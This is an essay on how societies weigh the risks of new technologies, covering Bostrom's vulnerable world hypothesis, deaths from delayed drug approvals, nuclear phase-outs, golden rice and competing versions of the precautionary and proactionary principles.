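It is easiest to deal with a technology's harms before it spreads. The British historian of science David Collingridge explained why people often fail to do so. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Once the effects are clear, firms, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist attempts to control it. The car is a good example of this problem, which is called the Collingridge dilemma. By the time Americans understood smog, they had built suburbs and highways for drivers, and local zoning codes required businesses to provide parking.

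People have managed to control some technologies' risks, so the dilemma is not absolute. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, identifies several kinds of case in which they have succeeded. In one kind, the technology is new but does harm in a familiar way. Engineers don't have to understand a new engine completely to know that burning fuel produces fumes, because, in the article's words, innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Even then, control tends to come late. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulation eventually brought the pollution under control.

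Other technologies, mainly civil aviation and nuclear power, are complicated and could fail catastrophically, but a small number of competent organisations operate them and can build several layers of protection into each plant or aircraft. The worst nuclear accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will probably cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone, more than three times Chernobyl's likely toll. These figures support Deutsch's complaint that people neglected nuclear power as a good repair, but they don't support trial and error by itself, since nuclear engineers put much of the protection in place before the accidents it was meant to prevent.

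People are worse at predicting harm when its mechanism is new, when it depends mostly on how people respond to an invention, or when the technology has many uses. Politics can make the uncertainty worse. The ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters found that when nobody knows how many fish it is safe to catch, political pressure favours the most optimistic estimate, and fishermen catch too many. This pattern does not depend on new technology, but a similar pressure could affect a government's estimate of how much harm an industry is doing.

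*Social Control of Technological Risks* counts the history of late control of technology as a success only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse or change irreversibly before the rules are in place.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if an invention left no chance to recover from its harms. He compares creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, with some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

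His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, but nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In the imagined history, Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but some students would have worked out why, and the government could hardly have got rid of all glass and metal. Eventually many people would have known how to destroy a city, and some would have done it.

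Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which is roughly the world's present one, has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. The hypothesis covers disasters well short of extinction, since devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half the world's economic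 output for over a decade.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- **Type 1.** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough to cause it, as with the easy nuclear weapons.
- **Type 2a.** Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction. During the Cold War each superpower could have answered a nuclear attack from its submarines. If both sides had been able to track and destroy those submarines, whichever struck first might have escaped retaliation, and fear alone could have started a war.
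- **Type 2b.** Huge numbers of people gain an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a world in which greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3.
- **Type 0.** A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people cause devastation by accident. An example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into a different form of matter.

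Bostrom considers the physics experiment in the last type extremely unlikely to go wrong. He worries more about errors in the calculations behind that conclusion. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with an upper limit of 8. The explosion was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Some years earlier, scientists had also calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

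The repair argument fails for a different reason in each type. A Type 0 disaster could leave nobody to make the repair, and in a Type 2b case no individual has enough reason to pay for it. A Type 1 vulnerability ends when someone finds affordable protection, but for some weapons no protection may be possible, which would leave the world permanently vulnerable however quickly people invented things. Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it doesn't.

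Deutsch objects that the urn is a bad model. In his interview with Walker, he argues that every white ball people draw reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge, especially fundamental knowledge, protects them from dangers they don't yet know about. He says that earlier civilisations died from knowing too little about things like hygiene and irrigation, and that none died from too much science. He concludes that people should draw faster. But he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the next ball could be black.

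How much this objection helps depends on how quickly the danger falls. Suppose the next major invention has a 1% chance of being a black ball. If that chance never changes, the probability of surviving 500 inventions is less than 1%. If each invention makes the next one 10% less dangerous, the chance of never drawing a black ball is about 90%, even over an unlimited number of inventions. If each makes the next only 1% less dangerous, the chance is about 37%. Deutsch gives good reasons to think that knowledge offers some protection, but he doesn't estimate how quickly it reduces the danger. Some inventions also make dangerous ones easier to reach, which Bostrom pictures as strings between the balls, so that drawing one pulls out others.

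Patel also raised the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that destroying things is much cheaper than building them and is getting cheaper. Deutsch replied that humanity has become far safer over its history. Plagues once killed a third of the population or more, and an asteroid that would have ended the species at any time in the past two million years would now, he says, "just mean higher taxation". That is a strong point about natural dangers, but Cowen's argument concerns attacks by people, who can look for gaps in a defence. Deutsch takes this danger seriously too. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, John Horgan asked him what worried him most about the world. He answered that people with evil ideologies might obtain weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody had a plan for protecting everyone else.

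### Surveillance and global governance

Bostrom rejects a halt to all technological development because it would be nearly impossible to enforce and because he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He also expects little from making people less malicious. The number of would-be destroyers needed to devastate civilisation could be one or a thousand, depending on the technology, so halving the number of such people might cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%.

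That leaves two general remedies. The first is policing good enough to stop almost anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. At $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. The second remedy is global governance that can stop states from using a black-ball technology or refusing to police it.

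Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build these safeguards after a black ball (a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it) comes into view. Someone could publish a dangerous method online tomorrow, whereas a worldwide surveillance system would take years to build. International agreement can take even longer. Both superpowers understood the danger of nuclear war, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

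Deutsch calls the proposal "a recipe for totalitarianism" and thinks it would also make civilisation less safe by slowing the growth of knowledge. Bostrom himself lists many of the dangers. Despots could use the surveillance to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to suppress unpopular ways of life. A world government that adopted a bad ideology might last forever, since there would be no other country to show that people could live differently. Even a system built only for emergencies would be available to whoever took power later. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use it, but admits he doesn't know how well this would work.

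A permanent global tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so surveillance must be judged by the same standard as the technologies it guards against. If it cut the chance of devastation from 10% to 2% but carried a 10% chance of permanent tyranny, and the two outcomes were equally bad, it would leave the world worse off. Nobody can defend precise figures for either risk. Bostrom claims only that the possibility of a black ball is a reason to adopt these measures, and a stronger reason the more probable a black ball is. He makes no overall judgement about whether the world should adopt them.

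He also proposes much milder steps, such as background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines. Deutsch might accept some such measures. When Patel asked about experiments that make viruses more dangerous to study them, Deutsch said he would not want to stop research merely because it might produce new knowledge, but that it could be reasonable to research laboratory safety first. He agreed that pausing the experiments in the meantime would be reasonable in principle, though he doubted that every laboratory would need to stop.

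## Whether inaction is neutral: the cost of waiting

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *The Hidden Cost of Saying No* (1975), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that pausing an experiment until laboratories are safer can do harm, even if it seems harmless because an experiment that nobody performs cannot go wrong. A year earlier, the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists had asked their colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Dyson thought they had examined the dangers of the experiments closely but had barely considered the harm of delaying them.

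In a letter to Berg that June, Dyson blamed professional manners. Biologists, he wrote, like to say that they work for fun, or that they want to understand cancer rather than cure it, because anyone who claims to work for humanity sounds like a hypocrite. As an outsider, he felt free to make the claim for them. He wrote that the fate of "the starving millions of India" might depend on a technique from Berg's experiments, and that for their sake people should take risks they would not take just to satisfy curiosity. In 1974 he had made a similar complaint about drug approval, according to *A Little Science*, Reason's review of his essays.

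The argument that inaction is not neutral starts with the deaths that better technology could prevent. If the technology arrives later, some people die who would otherwise have lived. On this view, whoever decides to wait is choosing an outcome that has victims, and should count them alongside anyone the technology might harm.

The first step, that people die for lack of better technology, is true but easy to exaggerate. *Why safety is not safe*, an online essay, says that over fifty million people a year die for lack of more advanced technology. Only about sixty million people die each year in total, so the figure must include most deaths from old age, which nobody yet knows how to prevent. The second step, that delay therefore causes deaths, holds only when the delay changes the date on which people get the technology. If a company needs a year to build its factory anyway, a safety review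 carried out during that year causes no extra deaths.

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that regulators have a reason to be too slow, because the public blames them only for the deaths it notices. The people who die waiting lie in "an invisible graveyard", since nobody can identify them.

Andreessen takes the third step to its extreme when he calls it a form of murder to slow AI that would have prevented deaths. Murder normally requires an intention to kill, which a legislator who votes for safety tests does not have. By the same reasoning, people who rush AI would be murdering anyone it kills. Fortune (2023) raised the possibility that AI could end lives, and asked whether anyone was seriously trying to slow AI in science and medicine. A government could restrict the most powerful general systems while leaving specialised medical ones alone, so the number of deaths would depend heavily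 on which systems it slowed.

### Status quo bias and the reversal test

People may also overlook what they lose by waiting because they favour whatever already exists. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. It cites a study in which two groups of Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group that already had very reliable service, 60.2% wanted to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% wanted to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. Some customers may have preferred the service they had because they had arranged their lives around it. But in another experiment, on imaginary investments, an option became much more popular when researchers merely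 described it as the one the person already held.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse, the test is to ask her whether decreasing it would make things better. If she thinks a decrease would also make things worse, she has to explain why the present amount happens to be the best one, since most possible amounts are not. If she can't, she is probably attached to the status quo.

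They apply the test to the length of human life. The US President's Council on Bioethics expressed many qualms about using medicine to extend the healthy lifespan, but said that it would not favour shorter lives. It should therefore have given a reason to think that the present lifespan was about right, but it dropped the subject without giving one.

A second version, the double reversal test, deals with the objection that change itself is disruptive or risky. In one example, pollution is about to take ten years off everybody's life, and a safe treatment can permanently add ten. Most people would accept the treatment. Decades later the pollution clears, so people can expect to live ten years longer than they did before the pollution. Hardly anyone would pollute the air again to prevent this. That is a strong reason to accept the treatment even if there were no pollution, because it would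 lead to the same longer lives.

The test does not support every change. If a treatment made everybody four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit, so it is reasonable to leave height alone. Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in another way, which Bostrom and Ord fail to recognise, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than the two suppose.

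The test is meant for quantities like the length of a safety review. Someone who objects to cutting a twelve-month drug review to six months should say whether eighteen would be better. If not, she needs a reason to think that twelve is close to ideal. One possible reason is that the early months of a review may uncover most of the serious faults and the later months very few. But accelerationists who would abolish the review and precautionary thinkers who would double it both pass the test easily, since neither group defends the present length. The test also can't show whether a new technology is safe. Bostrom and Ord's main example, a treatment that raises intelligence, is assumed to be medically safe, whereas people who ask for more testing usually doubt that the technology is safe.

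Laws can contain the same bias. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, contrasts agencies that set standards for familiar hazards with agencies that screen new products. A screening agency can reject a product without knowing anything about its dangers, because the maker must prove it acceptable. Meanwhile, people keep using older products that may be worse.

### Deaths from late drugs

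Researchers know more about the harm from delaying drugs than from delaying most other technologies, because countries approve the same drug at different times. Caution's great success came when Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. According to figures that Yudkowsky repeats, about 10,000 children worldwide had malformations, but only 17 in the United States. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimates that approval might have harmed another 10,000 to 19,000 American children.

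Gieringer thinks the FDA was lucky. Thalidomide's effects failed to appear in 13 of 22 later animal experiments, so more laboratory tests might well have cleared it. The decisive evidence came from children in countries that had already approved the drug. This complicates the argument that every country should be as cautious as the United States was, but waiting still gave the United States time to see that evidence.

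In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, which they could previously sell unless the FDA objected. Congress also required proof that a drug works, although, as *New Rules for New Drugs* points out, nobody had questioned whether thalidomide worked. The average review took 7 months in 1962 and 30 months in 1967, according to *Deadly Overcaution*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation.

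To estimate how many deaths such delays caused, Gieringer consulted death statistics and medical experts. He concluded that new drugs had reduced the American death rate by between 50 and 102 deaths per 100,000 people from 1950 to 1977. He calculated that if every drug had come a year later, 37,000 to 76,000 more people would have died per decade. After adjusting for reviews that lasted 8 to 19 months, and leaving tuberculosis out of the lower figure, he arrived at 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. He compared this with the roughly 5,000 deaths and injuries per decade that FDA rules prevented relative to laxer rules abroad.

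Yudkowsky appears to give these figures as casualties per year. If so, both sides of his comparison are ten times too large. The ratio stays the same, but the estimate of deaths from delay falls to between 2,100 and 12,000 a year.

Gieringer acknowledges that his estimate is rough. He had to guess how much of the fall in deaths was due to drugs, and he assumed that a delay in approval postpones all of a drug's benefits by the same amount. But drugs for high blood pressure, which account for much of the total, were underused for more than a decade after the first approvals, until public campaigns made them popular. Most of the gains he measured also came from drugs the FDA approved before 1962, when delays were short. On the other hand, he leaves out disability that earlier approval would have prevented, and drugs that companies never developed because approval was too expensive.

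He also measures the harms and benefits of FDA review against different alternatives. He counts the deaths from the entire review, as if the alternative were instant approval, but counts only the injuries and deaths that American rules prevented beyond what foreign rules would have prevented. He could fairly compare the FDA with foreign regulators by counting only the deaths from the extra months Americans waited, or with instant approval by including the harm from every dangerous drug that any review keeps off the market. Either correction would help the FDA, though we can't tell from his figures whether it would reverse the result.

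Individual drugs provide firmer evidence. In 1981 a trial showed that the heart drug timolol could prevent 6,500 to 10,000 American deaths a year from second heart attacks. The FDA approved this use seven months later, and Gieringer puts the deaths in the meantime at about 4,000 to 5,800. Even this estimate may be too high, because doctors could legally have prescribed a similar drug already on sale, though few liked to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. Econlib (2017) repeats a larger claim by Sam Kazman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, that a delay of about three years in approving misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by painkillers, caused between 20,000 and 50,000 deaths. Kazman multiplied the lives the drug could save each year by the length of the delay, which assumes that it would have been fully adopted from the start.

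### How strict approval should be

These estimates don't establish how strict a regulator should be. Researchers usually design clinical trials so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective and an effective drug has about a 20% chance of looking useless. They use much the same limits for every disease, although the consequences of each mistake differ enormously from one disease to another.

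Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, look for the trial size and approval threshold that would do the least expected harm to patients. They estimate the harm of giving patients a useless drug with side effects and the harm of leaving them with the untreated disease, using American data on the death and disability that each disease causes. They then multiply each harm by the probability of the corresponding mistake and add the harm to patients during the trial itself.

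An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) finds that the best limit on the chance of approving a useless drug is 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, about eleven times the usual limit. Only 1% of patients with the most advanced form survive for five years, so they lose far more by missing a drug that works than by trying one that doesn't. The best limit is 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. It is only 1.2% for prostate cancer, so by this method the usual standard is too lax for that disease.

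The results depend on debatable estimates of how bad the side effects would be and how likely an untested drug is to work. The second estimate might change with the rule, because if more than a quarter of useless drugs for pancreatic cancer could pass, companies would have more reason to put useless drugs through trials. I therefore trust the direction of the results more than the exact figure.

The method is Bayesian, meaning it combines prior information with new data. The FDA has issued draft guidance on using Bayesian methods as the main analysis in drug trials. A January 2026 commentary, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, criticizes the guidance's first proposed approach for still starting from the usual rate of false positives.

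### Nuclear power and golden rice

After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel instead, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compares regions to estimate how much the higher prices reduced electricity use and increased deaths in very cold weather. In 21 cities with 28% of the population, it attributes about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. The evacuation had killed roughly 1,230 people, and radiation almost nobody. The shutdown therefore probably killed more people than the accident did, especially as the estimate leaves out most of the country and all deaths from air pollution. But cheaper electricity for poor households might have saved many of these people even with the reactors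 closed.

Germany responded to the Fukushima accident by speeding up its withdrawal from nuclear power. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly power station records and machine learning to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The researchers first put the total cost at $12 billion a year, then lowered it to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the version published in 2022. They still thought this was much larger than any reasonable estimate of the cost of the accidents avoided.

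These are good studies, but both governments closed working reactors that people depended on. The studies therefore show how much harm withdrawing an established technology can do, and are weaker evidence of the harm from delaying a new one.

Golden rice is a closer match. It is a genetically modified rice that produces beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in poor countries, and Freethink's *Technophobia has a body count* blames unfounded fear for keeping such crops from millions of people in Africa and Asia. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, estimate that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay. (At sixty years per child, that would be about 23,000 deaths.) They also calculate that the delay would have made economic sense only if the government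 saw at least $199 million a year in hidden costs from the rice.

Their estimate assumes that farmers could have grown the rice from the early 2000s, which is doubtful. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that researchers announced a replacement in 2005 with up to 23 times as much. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argue that the rice was late mainly because breeders struggled to match the yields of varieties farmers already grew. Opposition has had some effect, since a Philippine court revoked the permits in 2024, three years after the government approved cultivation. But a count of deaths from opposition should include only those caused by the delay that opponents added, and nobody has measured that delay convincingly.

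### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it. Pushing a child into a pond is worse than failing to pull one out, even if both children drown. If the same holds for technology, a regulator could accept every number above and still regard a death caused by an approved drug as worse than a death caused by a delay in approving one.

The comparison depends on how much worse it is to cause harm than to allow it. If each casualty of a bad drug counted five times as much as a death from delay, Gieringer's estimate of 5,000 casualties would count as 25,000. That exceeds his lowest estimate of deaths from delay, 21,000, but not his highest, 120,000. Someone would have to weight the harm caused by bad drugs very heavily to ignore the deaths from delay altogether.

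Some of the apparent difference between acting and doing nothing may also be a mistake. Psychologists have found that people will choose to do nothing even when acting would lead to less harm and no moral rule seems to forbid it. Bostrom and Ord mention these findings, but their tests concern only consequences, and they leave open whether there are moral limits on what people may do to bring about good ones.

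A better reply is that a regulator who forbids a drug prevents others from helping, rather than merely failing to help. If a company wants to sell the drug and a dying patient wants to buy it, the regulator is like someone who holds back a rescuer at the edge of the pond. If the regulator approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, the company made the drug and the regulator failed to stop it. On this view, the distinction between doing and allowing harm can count against prohibition. It gives a stronger defense to a scientist who decides not to pursue a line of research, since she has obstructed nobody. Berg's request for a voluntary postponement was closer to this case than to a ban.

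### Risks that others have to bear

Gieringer would let companies sell unapproved drugs with a prominent warning, because patients can agree to take them. Most of the danger would fall on people who had accepted it. Teira replies in *A Defence of Pharmaceutical Paternalism* that libertarian patients who want to make an informed decision should ask for full disclosure. There isn't much to disclose until somebody runs good trials, and a company has less reason to pay for them if it can sell the drug first. Gieringer also acknowledges that even medicines sometimes endanger other people, as when careless use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria.

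Bystanders, such as people who would catch an escaped virus, have not agreed to the risk. Accelerationists can answer that sick people never agreed to wait, either. That is true, so delay can't be treated as the option everyone has agreed to. But the two positions are still not equal, because a person can have a right that others not expose her to a serious danger without having a right that they expose a third person to it for her benefit.

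### How certain the benefits are

The evidence that delay harms people is stronger in some cases than in others. By the time the FDA considered timolol's new use, a trial had already shown that it saved lives. Golden rice existed, but nobody knew how many farmers would plant it. Dyson was describing a technique that nobody had invented. Recombinant DNA did give diabetics human insulin by 1982, but India fed its growing population mainly with conventionally bred crops, fertiliser and irrigation. Dyson had said only that India's fate might depend on Berg's work, but a claim that weak could justify almost any experiment.

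Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty applies to benefits as well as harms. They imagine a tribe of early hominids debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or medicine, so it would have badly underestimated the benefits if it had counted only those it could predict. This is a fair warning against ignoring unknown benefits, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how large they are. A critic can imagine unknown disasters just as easily. Any estimate of the deaths a future technology might prevent should also be discounted for the chance that it never works.

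### Waiting and never acting

A delay also does much less harm than a permanent refusal. If a drug would save 10,000 people a year, a one-year review leads to 10,000 preventable deaths, while a ban leads to another 10,000 every year until someone lifts it or finds a substitute. Berg and his colleagues wanted a pause, and most of the work resumed after scientists agreed on safety guidelines in 1975. Dyson told Berg that he disagreed with nothing in his letter, but he still wanted the biologists to consider how much time and flexibility their rules would take away, and what "bureaucratic vexations" they would add. A pause can turn into a ban when the people who impose it never say what evidence would end it.

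The value of a delay depends on what people can learn from it. Suppose that the year-long review of this drug has a 10% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise kill 100,000 people. The review then saves 10,000 lives on average, the same as the number of people who die because of the delay. If the chance is 2%, it saves 2,000 and regulators should shorten it, but at 30% it saves 30,000 and patients as a group are better off waiting. A second year would need its own justification, because the first would probably have found the faults easiest to find.

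The argument from delay therefore means that the harms of caution must be counted, a requirement Max More built into his proactionary principle. It does not show that faster is better, because delay causes the same 10,000 deaths in all three versions of the example, and only one version favours speed. For technologies that could kill far more people than they save in a year, such as the AI systems in Bostrom's 2026 calculation, even a small chance of catching a fatal fault could justify a long wait.

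## The precautionary principle and the proactionary principle

A drug regulator can estimate how many people would die from delaying a drug and how many from approving a bad one. Regulators of newer technologies often have no such estimates and need a rule for deciding without them. Under the precautionary principle, they act against a threat before anyone has proved it. Under the proactionary principle, which grew out of a 2004 conference held by the philosopher Max More's Extropy Institute, they protect people's freedom to innovate and take into account what would be lost through each restriction. Governments have written precaution into many laws and treaties. In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) wrote that they knew of no official policy that cites the proactionary principle.

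### What Rio and Wingspread require

Precautionary rules grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s. The best known is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. This rules out one argument for doing nothing, but it doesn't require bans or assign the burden of proof. People who want a restriction still have to show that a serious threat exists and that the measure is cost-effective, though they no longer have to prove that the harm will happen.

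Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in January 1998 and agreed on a stronger rule. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published it in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under this rule, people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The harm need not be serious, nor the precautions cost-effective. The person who wants to carry out the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". According to SEHN, those responsible must vouch for the activity's harmlessness and answer for any damage.

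How heavy this burden is depends on what counts as proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it a misconception that a company would have to prove safety with absolute certainty, which nobody could do. The company has to prove safety to some agreed standard. If the burden fell on its critics instead, they would have to prove harm to such a standard. Who bears the burden also affects what people find out, because a company that must show its product is safe has a reason to test it, while one that can sell the product until somebody proves harm may prefer not to know.

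The precautionary principle can take many forms between the Rio Declaration's and an outright ban. The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguishes four versions. Suppose scientists suspect, but can't show, that a pesticide does great harm to bees. Under the mildest version, the government may restrict the pesticide despite the doubt. Under a stricter one, it keeps use below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. Under another, it requires farmers to use the best available technology to contain the pesticide, unless its makers show that there is no appreciable risk. Under the strictest, it bans the pesticide until its makers show that there is no appreciable risk.

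*Precautions & nature* reports twenty or more definitions of the precautionary principle and notes that they are incompatible, so a country that adopts "the" principle has decided very little. For example, Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

### Jonas on the worse forecast

Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, gave precaution much of its philosophical basis. Jonas thought experience was a good guide when people's actions mostly affected their neighbours, but a much poorer one now that technology lets them change the whole world. People therefore have to act on uncertain forecasts, some hopeful and some terrible.

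Jonas argued that the worse forecast should prevail when humanity's existence is at stake. People may gamble with their own savings, but not with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). The hope of a better life can't justify such a bet, because people can live without the improvement, whereas extinction would leave nobody to benefit. Jonas also recommended a "heuristics of fear", using fear to find out what to protect. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) explains that people recognise what matters when they see that they might lose it.

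Critics of the precautionary principle object that anyone who systematically gives less weight to good news will end up with false beliefs. Defenders can answer by separating belief from action. A regulator may believe that a chemical is probably harmless and still restrict it, just as mechanics may ground an aircraft that is probably sound.

Jonas's rule is harder to apply when both options could lead to disaster. Research on a virus might start a pandemic, but without the research people might be defenceless against a natural one. The rule can't be used to choose between them until someone compares the two dangers, which requires the kind of estimate that people hoped the rule would let them avoid.

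### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers a strong version of the principle, which requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He argues that because regulation usually creates possible risks too, the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating in almost every case, so it "leads in no direction at all".

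One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration wanted to lower it to 10. Estimates of the lives this would save ranged from 5 to 112 a year, at a cost of more than $200 million, or roughly $2 million to $40 million per life. The strong principle seems to require the lower limit. But Christine Todd Whitman, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency, said that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies in the West and Midwest to close, and that their customers then dug wells and got even worse water. A stricter limit could therefore lead some people to drink more arsenic.

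Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, they assume that nature is benign, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. For example, a regulator who thinks only about arsenic in the public water supply will find the choice easy.

He doesn't object to weak versions like Rio's. He calls them truisms, but useful ones, since nearly a fifth of Americans in one survey agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain to be a problem. Even the Wingspread group wanted decision-makers to examine every alternative, including doing nothing, so few careful defenders hold the version he attacks. But defenders still have to explain how to choose when every option carries a risk.

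### Gardiner's four conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. As a general rule, it is much too cautious. Suppose one option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option because 6 is better than 5. But if there is a 99% chance that things will go well, the first option has an expected value of 6.99, compared with 14.9 for the second.

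Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely unreliable.
- The people deciding care little about any gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

His everyday example is insurance. A family can live with paying the premium, but not with losing an uninsured house. He also thinks disagreements about precautions against climate change are mostly about whether the conditions hold.

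In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel objects that the conditions make the choice too easy. If a cheap precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe, almost any sensible rule will recommend it. Governments mostly need help when a precaution is expensive or might fail, and in those cases it is unclear whether they should use maximin.

An example from Hansson shows how much the choice of rule matters. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, but the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson assigns a value of −5 to that harm and −12 to the death of the lake.

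| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers by itself | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, since its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Some economists prefer minimax regret, which selects the action with the smallest maximum regret. Adding the chemical can leave someone at most 5 points below the best available result, while doing nothing can leave them 7 below it, so this rule selects the chemical. Both rules are meant to be careful under uncertainty, but here they recommend opposite actions.

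### Steel's consistency test

Steel's own proposal starts from the Rio text's idea that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. Regulators then specify how much evidence of what harm is enough to justify which precaution. The result must be proportionate. For Steel, this means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also be grounds for rejecting it, and that regulators should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test.

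The arsenic case shows how this would work. Suppose the rule is "if there is some evidence that a policy increases people's exposure to arsenic, avoid it". This counts against both the old limit and a strict limit that drives people to dig wells, so the government cannot use the rule to justify the strict limit on its own. The government might be able to justify a strict limit combined with money for small water companies, which would remove the reason for digging. If paying for household filters worked equally well and cost less, the government should do that instead.

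This is a good answer to Sunstein, because it lets a government rule out some precautions without ruling out all of them. Steel points out that ignoring risks below some minimum level of evidence would not be enough, since the evidence for a precaution's side effects may also reach that level.

Steel argues that regulators should choose a safety target and then require as little evidence as possible without making the rule contradict itself. Two governments with different targets could follow this method correctly and reach opposite decisions. Steel also argues that societies have acted too late more often than too early, a claim that depends on what studies of past false alarms show.

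### Ruin and repeated bets

Another repair is to reserve the principle for the worst dangers. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose using it only when a harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, meaning a loss from which the system can't recover. For local harms, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

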